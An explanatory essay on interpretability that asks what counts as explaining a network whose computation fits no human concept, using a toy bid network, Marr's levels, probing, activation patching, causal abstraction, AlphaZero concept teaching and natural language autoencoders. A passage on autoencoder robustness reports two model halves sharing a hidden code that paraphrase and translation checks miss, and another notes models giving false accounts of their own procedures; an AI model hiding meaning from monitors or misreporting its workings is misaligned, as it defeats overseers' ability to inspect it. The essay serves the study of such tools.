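# What counts as an explanation when a model's computation matches no human concept

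## Three ways to describe what a network computes

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image recognisers and most of what people now call AI. Engineers write a training program that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does its job well. Those numbers encode a procedure that nobody wrote, and interpretability researchers try to work out from the numbers what that procedure is.

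Sometimes a network's computation can be described in familiar terms. For example, part of a chess program might keep track of which pieces are under attack. But some networks compute with quantities that no person would think of while doing the same task, such as a sum of cosines in a network that does arithmetic. Researchers disagree about what would count as explaining such a network.

### Weights, activations and layers

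A neural network performs a long series of simple calculations. Each of its units, or neurons, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the outputs of earlier ones. The weights stay the same after training, while the neurons' outputs, called activations, change with the network's input.

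Here is a complete network for a very small job. Two people have made sealed bids, a and b, neither below zero, and the network has to output the higher one. One neuron computes ReLU(a − b), a second passes b along unchanged, and the output adds the two:

ReLU(a − b) + b

With bids of 7 and 3, the first neuron holds 4, the second holds 3, and the output is 7. With bids of 2 and 5, the neurons hold 0 and 5, and the output is 5. For every pair of bids, the network outputs the larger one.

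Large language models are built from the same components, arranged in a more elaborate structure called a transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of activations for each one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes this list, the residual stream, as a shared channel to which each layer adds its results. Attention layers move information between positions. For each token, they score the tokens up to that point for relevance, then average what those tokens carry, weighted by the scores. The other layers, MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), consist of ordinary neurons like the ones above and work on each position separately.

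### Marr's levels

The usual way of separating a task from the procedure that carries it out comes from David Marr, who studied vision at MIT in the 1970s. By then, neuroscientists had found cells in the frog's retina that fire for small dark moving objects and cells in the cortex that seemed to fire for hands. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) argued that these discoveries explained less than they appeared to. Finding a hand-detecting cell didn't explain why it was there or how to build one from simpler cells, and the neuroscientists who found such cells couldn't write a program to do the same job.

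Marr proposed describing any information-processing machine at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The top level covers what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds because addition matches how people expect a bill to behave: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, splitting them into two piles doesn't change the total, and a refund cancels a purchase. The middle level covers how the machine represents the numbers and what algorithm it runs on them. For example, it might use decimal digits and add from the right, carrying as needed. The bottom level is the hardware, which can differ even when the algorithm is the same. A child with a pencil may add the same way the register does, and Marr mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, that plays perfect tic-tac-toe.

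The bid network looks like this at the three levels:

- What it computes: the larger of a and b, that is, the one number that equals one of the bids and is below neither. An auctioneer wants it because the highest bid wins.
- By what procedure: take the amount by which a exceeds b, count a shortfall as zero, and add the result to b.
- In what hardware: two neurons with ReLU, weights of 1 and −1 into the first, 0 and 1 into the second, 1 and 1 into the output. Below that, whatever chip does the multiplying.

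The levels constrain each other only loosely. A different program could compare the bids digit by digit from the left and copy out the winner. Another could compute a + b, add the size of the gap between them, and halve the total. All of these give the same answer every time, so a record of inputs and outputs, however long, can't show which one is running. (Marr did think behaviour could give hints, since different algorithms tend to break down in different ways under strain. These three don't break down.)

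Marr also argued that the top level should come first. An algorithm is easier to understand once one knows what problem it solves, much as feathers make sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. Identifying the problem is easy when a network is trained on one narrow task, because the researchers chose the task. It may be the hardest step when studying a part in the middle of a language model, since nobody specified what that part should compute.

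The number of levels need not be three. Marr's *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) listed four, and Poggio's *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012) listed five, with learning and evolution at the top. Poggio, who had developed the original scheme with Marr, added that any attempt at a complete list is arbitrary. Neural networks also blur the line between algorithm and implementation, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes. In the bid network, for example, ReLU is both a step in the algorithm and a component the builder had available.

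Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, raise a more serious difficulty, which is that anyone who has a network's weights already has an algorithm for what it does: multiply by these numbers, apply ReLU, repeat. That description is exact and complete, but they call this way of applying Marr's levels trivial because it leaves out what the activations represent and what the arithmetic accomplishes. An algorithm-level explanation therefore also has to name a procedure and match its steps to parts of the network. The two descriptions are nearly the same for a network with six weights but nothing alike for one with a billion.

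### Features, circuits and the tests for them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "the first bid is ahead by 4". In the bid network, that feature has its own neuron. Features often correspond instead to a direction in the activations, which is a particular weighted sum of several activations. For example, the winning bid is the sum of the two hidden neurons' activations, and neither neuron represents it alone.

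How easy a feature is to spot depends on the basis, the coordinates used to write down the activations. Instead of recording the two hidden neurons as (4, 3), one could record their sum and difference, (7, 1). This loses no information, and the first number is now the winning bid. Marr made a similar point about numerals. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal and 100101 in binary. A power of ten is easy to recognise in decimal but hard in binary, and the reverse is true for a power of two. The Fourier transform, which rewrites a function as a sum of waves of different frequencies, is also a change of basis. A graph of hourly temperatures over a year looks messy, but when the data is rewritten as waves, two stand out, one with a period of a day and one with a period of a year.

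The default basis for a network has one coordinate per neuron, but the features need not line up with it. Zhao describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This works as long as only a few of the features are active at once, though they still interfere with each other somewhat.

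A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation. If the two hidden neurons above were part of a language model, they would be its circuit for comparing bids, and finding them would be most of the work of explaining the comparison.

To look for features, researchers often train a probe, a small model that reads a chosen quantity from the activations. Probes take little compute, but it is easy to read too much into their results. A probe on the bid network could predict with perfect accuracy whether *a* leads by more than 10, even though the network doesn't use that threshold. Davies and Khakzar add that a sufficiently powerful probe can memorise the answers, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the network.

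An intervention gives stronger evidence. It is a deliberate change to a network's activations or weights to test an explanation of what a part does. In an ablation, the researcher removes a part, typically by setting its activation to zero. Ablating the first hidden neuron of the bid network makes the network always output b, which is wrong for bids of 7 and 3 but still right for 2 and 5. Someone who tested only pairs in which b wins would conclude that the neuron does nothing.

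In activation patching, the researcher copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Suppose the network is large enough that nobody can tell by looking what the first neuron's activation stands for, and three people have three guesses:

- It stands for the verdict "a wins", and the network then copies out a.
- It stands for the size of a's bid, and the network then picks the larger of that and b.
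- It stands for a's lead over b, and the network then adds the lead to b.

All three descriptions predict the right output for every pair of bids. To distinguish them, we can run the network on 7 and 3, take the activation of the first neuron, and insert it into a run on 2 and 5. If the activation means "a wins", the output should be 2. If it means "a bid 7", the output should be 7. If it means "a leads by 4", the output should be 9, which is not one of the bids. The network outputs 9, which matches the third meaning.

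This is roughly what researchers mean by faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network actually computes. All three guesses fit the behaviour, but only one is faithful. Results in real networks are rarely this clear. Zhao warns that the patched activation may not be the only cause of a behaviour even if the patch succeeds, and that it may still be relevant if the patch fails, since a second circuit may perform the same function.

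Zhao also separates faithfulness from legibility, meaning how easily a person can inspect and follow an explanation. A small diagram with neat labels may be easy to follow but leave out much of what matters, while a huge graph extracted by software may match the network closely and be unreadable.

### What "matches no human concept" can mean

The phrase "human concept" leaves open which concepts are meant and whose they are. A task concept is an idea that people use to think about the subject of a task, such as force in mechanics, a fork in chess, or carrying the one in addition. A network can relate to what people know in three ways.

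- Its intermediate quantities are task concepts. A network that worked out "a wins" and then copied out a would qualify, and an auctioneer would recognise every step.
- Its intermediate quantities are not task concepts, but mathematicians or engineers know the procedure. The real bid network probably belongs here. Hardly anyone picks a winning bid by cutting off a difference at zero and adding it back on. Electrical engineers, on the other hand, have long built rectifiers, circuits that block the negative half of a signal, and the R in ReLU comes from them.
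- Neither holds. One can imagine a network of three hundred neurons, each computing something like ReLU(0.31a − 0.47b + 0.02), whose outputs add up to the higher bid to within a penny, and for which nobody can find a shorter account of why.

The rectifier sort of network and the three-hundred-neuron sort pose very different problems, though people tend to describe them in the same words. If the procedure is already in a textbook, an engineer can read up on it, work out where it should fail and check, but there is nothing to read about a procedure that no textbook describes.

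The Fourier transform causes most of the confusion. It is a human concept that mathematicians have taught for about two centuries, but it is a concept about procedure, and people don't think in frequencies when they do everyday addition. Saying that a network that adds using waves "uses no human concept" is therefore wrong if it means that people don't know the concept, though it is correct that people don't think of addition that way.

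Whether a concept describes the task or the method depends on where the analysis starts. In the 1976 paper, Marr used the Fourier transform to illustrate the top level, which specifies what to compute. Below that level are several algorithms for computing the transform, including the fast Fourier transform on a digital machine and an optical method that uses a laser and photographic plates. For an engineer analysing a radio signal, frequency is the subject matter, so it is a task concept. When a network uses the same transform to add numbers, the transform is part of the method.

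The boundaries also move over time, because a computation that fits no known procedure today may fit one next year, once someone recognises it or invents the mathematics. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the Fourier strategy in arithmetic networks as an example that people understood only in retrospect. The paper also distinguishes research that starts from a component and asks what role it plays from research that starts from a concept and looks for the component that represents it. A researcher who takes the second approach to the bid network, starting from a list of an auctioneer's concepts, will find that a probe can read off "a wins" and may stop there, even though the patching test has already ruled out that explanation.

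There are four main views of what would explain a network whose intermediate quantities are not task concepts. The first is that an explanation has to be in human concepts, though these can be new. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people should coin words for the concepts that machines have and humans lack. The second is that it's enough to identify the algorithm and show which parts of the network carry out which steps, whatever the intermediate quantities are. The third, more radical, is that no person needs to understand the explanation, provided that a formal calculation from the weights correctly predicts how the network will behave without running it on samples. The fourth, held by some researchers, is that an explanation should be judged by what it helps them do. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025)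 takes this view in describing why a team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that it can test on practical tasks.

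## The view that an explanation must use human concepts

People explain things so that the listener can do something afterwards, such as predict the next case or notice a mistake. Researchers who want explanations of neural networks in human concepts apply the same standard. A printout of the weights of the three-hundred-neuron bidding network would be exact, but reading it wouldn't let anyone do anything they couldn't do before, so on this view it isn't an explanation.

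Hewitt and colleagues build on this idea by treating interpretability as a problem of communication between people and machines. An account can be too detailed to communicate anything. For example, biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but that wasn't enough to understand the worm. A remark like "this chess program doesn't mind giving up pieces for a better position" is easy to follow but too vague to predict a move. Useful words fall between these extremes, because people stop using words that apply to almost nothing or to almost everything.

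Human language may not have the words this view requires. Hewitt and colleagues describe human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, and most interpretability research looks in the overlap. But when the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game astonished experts, and the general idea behind it, if there was one, is still unclear. Familiar words can mislead even where the concepts overlap. OpenAI researchers found a neuron that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new label, because people who see the familiar one may assume that the network's category matches theirs.

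"We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary" proposes coining words for concepts just beyond what people already grasp. One objection is that ordinary English can describe anything, given enough sentences. The paper replies that a long description is a poor substitute for a word, because without "house", nobody could go on to form "houseboat" or "courthouse". But if a long description will usually do, new words are a great convenience rather than a necessity, and "can't" is too strong. The paper has a better answer to people who expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close by itself as models improve. A machine that outperforms people can do things that people don't know how to do, so progress should widen the gap.

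### Teaching a model a new word

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before doing anything else with it. Adding a word therefore takes only a new embedding. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, do it like this:

1. Add a token that occurs in no existing text, and start it off with the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "single".
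2. Take a few hundred questions and append a request that contains the new word, along the lines of "Give me a ___ answer". Pair each with an answer that shows the intended concept (a one-sentence answer, say) and with one of the model's usual answers.
3. Adjust the new embedding, and nothing else, until the word makes the first sort of answer more likely and the second sort less so.
4. Ask the model for synonyms or a definition of the word.
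5. Replace the word in the prompt with the definition, and measure whether the answers change in the same way.

Since the weights never change, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

They tried this on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, with seven concepts including flattery, brevity and wrong answers. They measured how much of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples each method closed. On a ten-point flattery scale, for instance, the usual answers scored 1.6 and the examples 8.5. The new words closed 92% of the gap on average. Definitions closed 83%, though a stronger model had first condensed Gemma's answers to twelve questions into a single prompt. The best one-word synonyms closed 39%. Some results were much worse than these averages. A word that made Gemma overuse "like" closed the whole gap, but its definition closed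 only 32%.

Gemma's strangest synonym for a word that meant one-sentence answers was "lack". In the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt recalls that he at first took this for a negative result. Then the team asked Gemma for "a lack answer", and the average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

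"Lack" is good evidence that definitions should be tested, since anyone judging by plausibility would have rejected it. But it is hard to reconcile with the view that explanations are for people, because the test checks whether a model can use the definition, and "lack" passed even though a human reader would not understand the word that way.

All seven concepts also came from the researchers, who already had names for them. Attempts to teach a machine's concept to people have been more modest. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word on the highest-scoring ones. When asked for "extremely" good answers in this sense, Gemma produced answers that averaged 3.8 out of 5 by its own scoring, against 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones, which were often refusals. A person can learn from this that Gemma gives refusals lower scores. In the later work, a new word stood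 for "more probable according to Gemini", a property with no everyday name. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the word, and 28% when given five examples instead. The word gives people real control over Gemma's answers, but they can use it without learning what those answers have in common.

Both papers test the model's outputs. Two very different computations could respond to a word identically, as with the three programs for picking the higher bid. Models also give false accounts of their own procedures, for example when they explain how they add. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness. They count a word as a success if people can communicate something useful with it.

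### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Chess offers a more direct test of whether people can acquire a machine's concepts. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many human chess concepts in its activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people lack.

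AlphaZero picks moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The search yields a preferred line of play and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept accounts for the preference, and that it corresponds to a direction in the activations. They looked for a vector v such that

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t,

where z⁺(t) stands for the network's activations t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻(t) for those t moves into a rejected line. (For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality runs the other way.) Many vectors can satisfy this, so they took the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero. They searched only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

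The researchers then filtered the resulting vectors for teachability and novelty. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared it with a snapshot trained on random positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, they checked whether they could rebuild each vector more accurately from activations in AlphaZero's own games than from activations in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors.

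In the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the pupils were four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved puzzles on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The four players' scores went from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Overall, they answered 25% of the puzzles correctly before studying the calculations and 47% after. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

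In one puzzle, the natural move puts White's bishop on e3. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, and a queen sacrifice a few moves later works only because of this seemingly pointless detour. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

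Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and the sample is too small to support a stronger claim. They acknowledge that the lessons may only have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves, but they reply that top grandmasters do this all the time anyway. That's plausible, but a control group would have been more convincing. The study used training on random positions as a control for the snapshots but had no control for the grandmasters.

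If the lessons worked as intended, the grandmasters acquired concepts that nobody had put into words, since the researchers taught with examples and gave no labels. The researchers describe one concept as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that any such label oversimplifies. If an explanation has to be something a person can think with, such a concept may qualify, though the grandmasters couldn't easily teach it to others except by showing them the puzzles.

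### When probes for human concepts fail

Another chess network seems at first to lose human concepts in its later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The researchers trained three kinds of probe to detect six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to dislodge). In the early layers, the best probes were right up to 85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy was typically 50–65%, not far from guessing. Accuracy also fell when probes trained on ordinary chess were tested on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. For knight outposts, one probe dropped from 84% to 72%.

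Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations", but their own results give some reason to suspect that the probes are at fault instead. The most flexible of the three probes, a small neural network that takes the activations at every token as input, scored 57–67% on ordinary chess, while the simplest scored 77–86%. A flexible probe can in principle learn whatever a simple one can, so its low scores suggest a shortage of training examples. The test suite that supplied the ordinary positions has only 1,500 of them. When Schut and colleagues fitted concept vectors to the same suite in AlphaZero, the vectors ordered unseen positions correctly about 90–92% of the time, even in late layers. AlphaZero is a different network, so this doesn't refute the finding, but it shows that a network can play strongly and still have readable human concepts near its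 output.

The decline with depth is harder to attribute to the probes, since all three kinds show it. Something does change between layer 2 and layer 15, but a network can use a concept and then discard it. When the bid network turns bids of 7 and 3 into an output of 7, a probe on the output can't tell which bidder won, even though the output is an ordinary number. Late layers in a chess network have to produce a move, and they may no longer need to represent the reasons for it.

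A failed probe is weak evidence about what a layer does contain. To show that a network uses an alien concept, researchers have to find the concept, change it, and see how the network's behavior changes. Schut and colleagues did part of this for human concepts. When they pushed AlphaZero's activations along a concept's vector, it solved more puzzles involving that concept.

### Letting a language model write the description

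Coining words one at a time is slow. Since 2025, several groups have instead trained language models to describe activations in ordinary English, which tests the claim that existing vocabulary is good enough.

In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues train a model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The training data includes conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and exercises in predicting the text around an activation. In one demonstration, the researchers trained a model to hint at the word "tree" without ever saying it, and the oracle named the word. It is hard to know where an oracle's answer comes from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, as anyone who had read the text could.

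*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that explains activations without needing questions about them. It starts with two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, writes a few short passages about an activation. The other, the reconstructor, produces a reconstruction of the activation from those passages alone. Both first train on text summaries written by Anthropic's model Claude. The verbalizer is then rewarded when the reconstruction is close to the original activation. On a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect, the pair scores 0.3–0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6–0.8 after further training.

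The descriptions have led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before the switch, as if the user were secretly a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English, paired with answers still in the original language. Anthropic now also uses the method when it audits models before release.

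The training doesn't reward truth, however, and the verbalizer produces false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of such errors, which further training didn't reduce. They add that the invented details are usually close to the subject, that claims about themes are more reliable than claims about details, and that true claims tend to recur from one token to the next. They advise readers to look for themes and confirm anything important by other means. These checks all concern claims about the text, which a reader can look up, but the interesting claims are about what the model is doing with the text, and those are much harder to check.

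Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training goal itself. A description can pick out one activation from many without being true of it, as a library's shelf mark picks out a book. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Slava Chalnev, who invented the method independently. His descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better.

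*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that began training with deliberately bad summaries, such as one that says a baking recipe is about dogs. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. In effect, the autoencoder's two halves shared a code in which "dogs" could stand for recipes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, which did little harm to the reconstruction. Those tests wouldn't expose this sort of code, because the French word for "dogs" can stand for recipes just as well. Even when training began with sensible summaries, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6%. The experiment used a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the decline may not carry over to larger ones. On three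 Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative with training.

Their best reply to the charge of invention is that editing a description can change the model's output. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed this to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. About half the time, the model switched its rhyme. The edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, so they tried another case, in which the prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit contained no number. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation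 influences the choice but deny that this shows it is a belief about rewards, since a stored instruction or a leaning towards certain outputs would respond the same way. The experiment can't decide between these descriptions because they all predict the same change, whereas the patching test on the bid network could decide between three meanings because each predicted a different number.

Researchers have since looked for sharper tests. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations to form analogies such as "king minus man plus woman". The descriptions mostly named the word that completes the analogy and rarely the subtracted word. This is encouraging because no passage of text produced the combined activation, so the verbalizer can't have merely recovered one. *Evaluating and Improving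 Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses tasks such as identifying the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. The researchers also asked the model the question directly, in 32 phrasings, to check that the descriptions draw on information missing from its direct answers.

As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, a description covers what an activation encodes at one point in the network, but not the algorithm that produced it or will use it next. Better tests won't remove this limit. A perfect description of the first neuron in the bid network would be "a leads by 4", which leaves out that the network then adds the lead to b.

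## The view that identifying the algorithm is enough

Anyone who knows that the bid network adds a's lead to b can work out how it will treat untested bids. Suppose the auction house starts to allow negative bids, and a is −2 and b is −5. The first neuron holds the lead, 3. The second should hold −5, but ReLU makes it zero, so the network outputs 3. A person who knew only that the network "picks the higher bid" would have expected −2. Someone who knows the procedure can also see how to fix the error, by adding 100 to both bids beforehand and subtracting 100 from the output.

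Researchers who think that identifying the algorithm is enough ask nothing more of an explanation. Their argument has three premises:

1. Some procedure produces the network's behaviour.
2. If a description matches that procedure step by step, and still matches when researchers intervene on the steps, people can use it to predict and control the behaviour.
3. Renaming the quantities in the description as task concepts would add nothing.

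If all this is right, it makes no difference whether a network computes with forks and carries or with cosines.

The weights are already a procedure, but one of the kind Davies and Khakzar call trivial, so the argument works only if there is a much shorter one. Sharkey and colleagues start from the idea that networks learn "neural algorithms", with different parts of the network learning different steps. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, acknowledge that some networks memorise answers or rely on bags of faulty heuristics. There may be no shorter procedure for networks like these or like the three-hundred-neuron bid network.

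A description that matches a model's computation allows prediction and control almost by definition. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, take explaining something to mean identifying what makes a difference to it, answering what would happen if things were different, and allowing some control over it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network in much the same way. Most of the difficulty is in saying when a description matches.

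The claim about renaming is the easiest to dispute, because a chess player who learns that a feature represents a fork can use everything they know about forks. But the benefit comes from that knowledge, not the word, and people also know a lot about algorithms.

### What a known algorithm brings

Mathematicians have studied some algorithms for centuries, and their theorems apply to any network that runs one of those algorithms. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, examined small transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had explained most of this kind of network with Fourier components, but had treated its MLP layer as a black box and checked what it does by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues recognised that the layer does numerical integration, estimating the area under a curve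 by adding up thin rectangles, one from each neuron.

Textbooks give a limit on this method's error. A rectangle is off only to the extent that the curve rises or falls across its width, so the rectangles' widths and the curve's steepest slope together limit the total error. In the non-linear part of the layer's calculation, the slope never exceeds 2, and the widths can be read from the weights. This gave Yip and colleagues a guarantee that covers all 3,481 pairs of inputs without running the layer on each of them. The computation needed for the check grows with the number of parameters, not the number of inputs, which would matter a great deal for a larger network. Their standard was lenient, since they counted a bound as meaningful if the possible error was smaller than the average size of the area, but a newly coined word for what the layer does would have provided no bound.

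The theory also shows where the method is fragile. The error limit for a rectangle grows with the square of its width, so one wide gap allows more error than several narrow ones with the same total width. An engineer who wanted to shrink the network would therefore know not to remove neighbouring rectangles.

### What it takes for a description to match

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that meet four conditions:

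- Model-level: the explanation is about the network itself and not the software around it. A chatbot combines a network with rules for choosing words, and often with tools such as web search. Someone who reads a chatbot's written reasoning is explaining the whole system.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist. An account on which the ether pushed a pen off a desk supplies a cause, but there is no ether.
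- Causal-mechanistic: it follows the chain of causes from beginning to end without gaps. "All metals expand when heated" is a law that leaves out how the expansion happens. An account in which the atoms vibrate harder and so move further apart fills the gap.
- Falsifiable: some experiment could show that it is wrong. Patching did this to the guess that the bid network's first neuron stands for "a wins".

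None of the conditions mentions human concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define faithfulness more exactly, calling an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the values it gives for each layer closely match the network's activations there, over some range of inputs. This is the right idea, but it leaves open how to compare one variable in an algorithm with several thousand activations.

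The theory of causal abstraction fills this in. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat the network L and the proposed algorithm H as two sets of variables, with a rule for computing each variable from the others. An intervention i overrides some of the rules, for instance by holding a variable at a chosen value. Two maps connect the network to the algorithm:

- τ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables.
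- ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm.

The algorithm matches the network exactly if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers, where Run(Lᵢ) is the state that the network reaches under the intervention. In other words, there are two routes to the same place. One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or one can translate the intervention and run the algorithm. Mathematicians say that the two routes commute. (The maps can leave some network states and interventions untranslated, but they have to reach every state of the algorithm and every intervention on it that is under consideration. If one intervention extends another, its translation must too.)

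The patching test on the bid network was an intervention of this kind. It held the first neuron at 4 with bids of 2 and 5, and the network gave 9. If τ maps the neuron's activation to a's lead, then ω maps the intervention to "set the lead to 4", the algorithm adds 4 to 5, and both routes give 9. If τ maps any positive activation to "a wins", the algorithm outputs a, which is 2, so the routes give different results.

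This is easy to get wrong. Geiger and colleagues illustrate their theory with a similar network, which finds the larger of two positive numbers by adding the gap between them to their sum and halving the total. They simplify it to an algorithm that records which number is larger and copies that number out. They present the algorithm as a valid abstraction, but it fails their own test. If the neurons for the gap keep their values from a run on 7 and 3, the network outputs 5.5 when given 2 and 5, while the algorithm would output 2. The error doesn't undermine their definition, but it shows why researchers need to run the interventions even when an algorithm looks obviously right.

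In the simplest version of the theory, each variable in the algorithm corresponds to its own group of neurons. When features lie along directions instead, researchers first change the basis and then apply the same condition. Geiger and colleagues demonstrate both versions on a task in which a network must classify two pairs of shapes as alike if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. This algorithm matched a network they had wired by hand under every intervention of the relevant kind, including more than half a million that combined activations from three different inputs. When they trained a network on the task, they could not see the algorithm in the weights, but they found a rotation of the activations under which the algorithm matched.

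Networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers often report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patching experiments in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Causal abstraction supports the claim that task concepts are unnecessary, since the equation applies whether or not anyone has a word for the variables. The test would be the same if the variable were the cosine of some multiple of a instead of "lead".

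### Short descriptions and human readers

An exact match isn't enough, because the full list of weights matches the network perfectly without explaining it. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, therefore score explanations on length as well as faithfulness. They use minimum description length, a principle from statistics, which counts the length of an explanation together with any corrections a reader would need to recover the network's behaviour from it. A vague explanation is short but needs many corrections. Gauderis and colleagues set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the shortest explanation that reaches it.

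They call their approach compositional because it explains both a network's parts and how they fit together. The explanation of each part must be detailed enough for a reader to reproduce that part's behaviour within a chosen tolerance. The length of the explanation has two components. Representation complexity is the length needed to describe the parts and the wiring between them. Interpretation complexity is the length needed to relate the parts to ideas the reader already has. Breaking a network into smaller pieces makes each piece simpler but adds wiring, and may leave pieces that mean nothing to the reader. Under Gauderis and colleagues' parsimony criterion, a new breakdown is better only if it reduces representation complexity by at least as much as it increases interpretation complexity.

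This puts the disagreement about human concepts on a single scale. Suppose that rewriting a layer as waves replaces thousands of weights with five frequencies. For an electrical engineer, that is almost pure gain. For someone who has never heard of a Fourier transform, learning about it might take more effort than the shorter description saves. Nobody has a good way to measure interpretation complexity, and as Gauderis and colleagues note, most research has gone into reducing the other component. They hope that the two usually decrease together, because the regularities a network relies on are often the ones people use to understand the same task.

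This hope relies on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligent system, and its weak form holds that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Both forms cover only systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for later work to define. Both also assume that people have as much time as they need, along with notes, tools and good explanations. The conjecture implies that networks contain few or no important "alien concepts", which are concepts that a network depends on but nobody could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they don't argue that the conjecture is true, only that interpretability can't succeed if its weak form is false.

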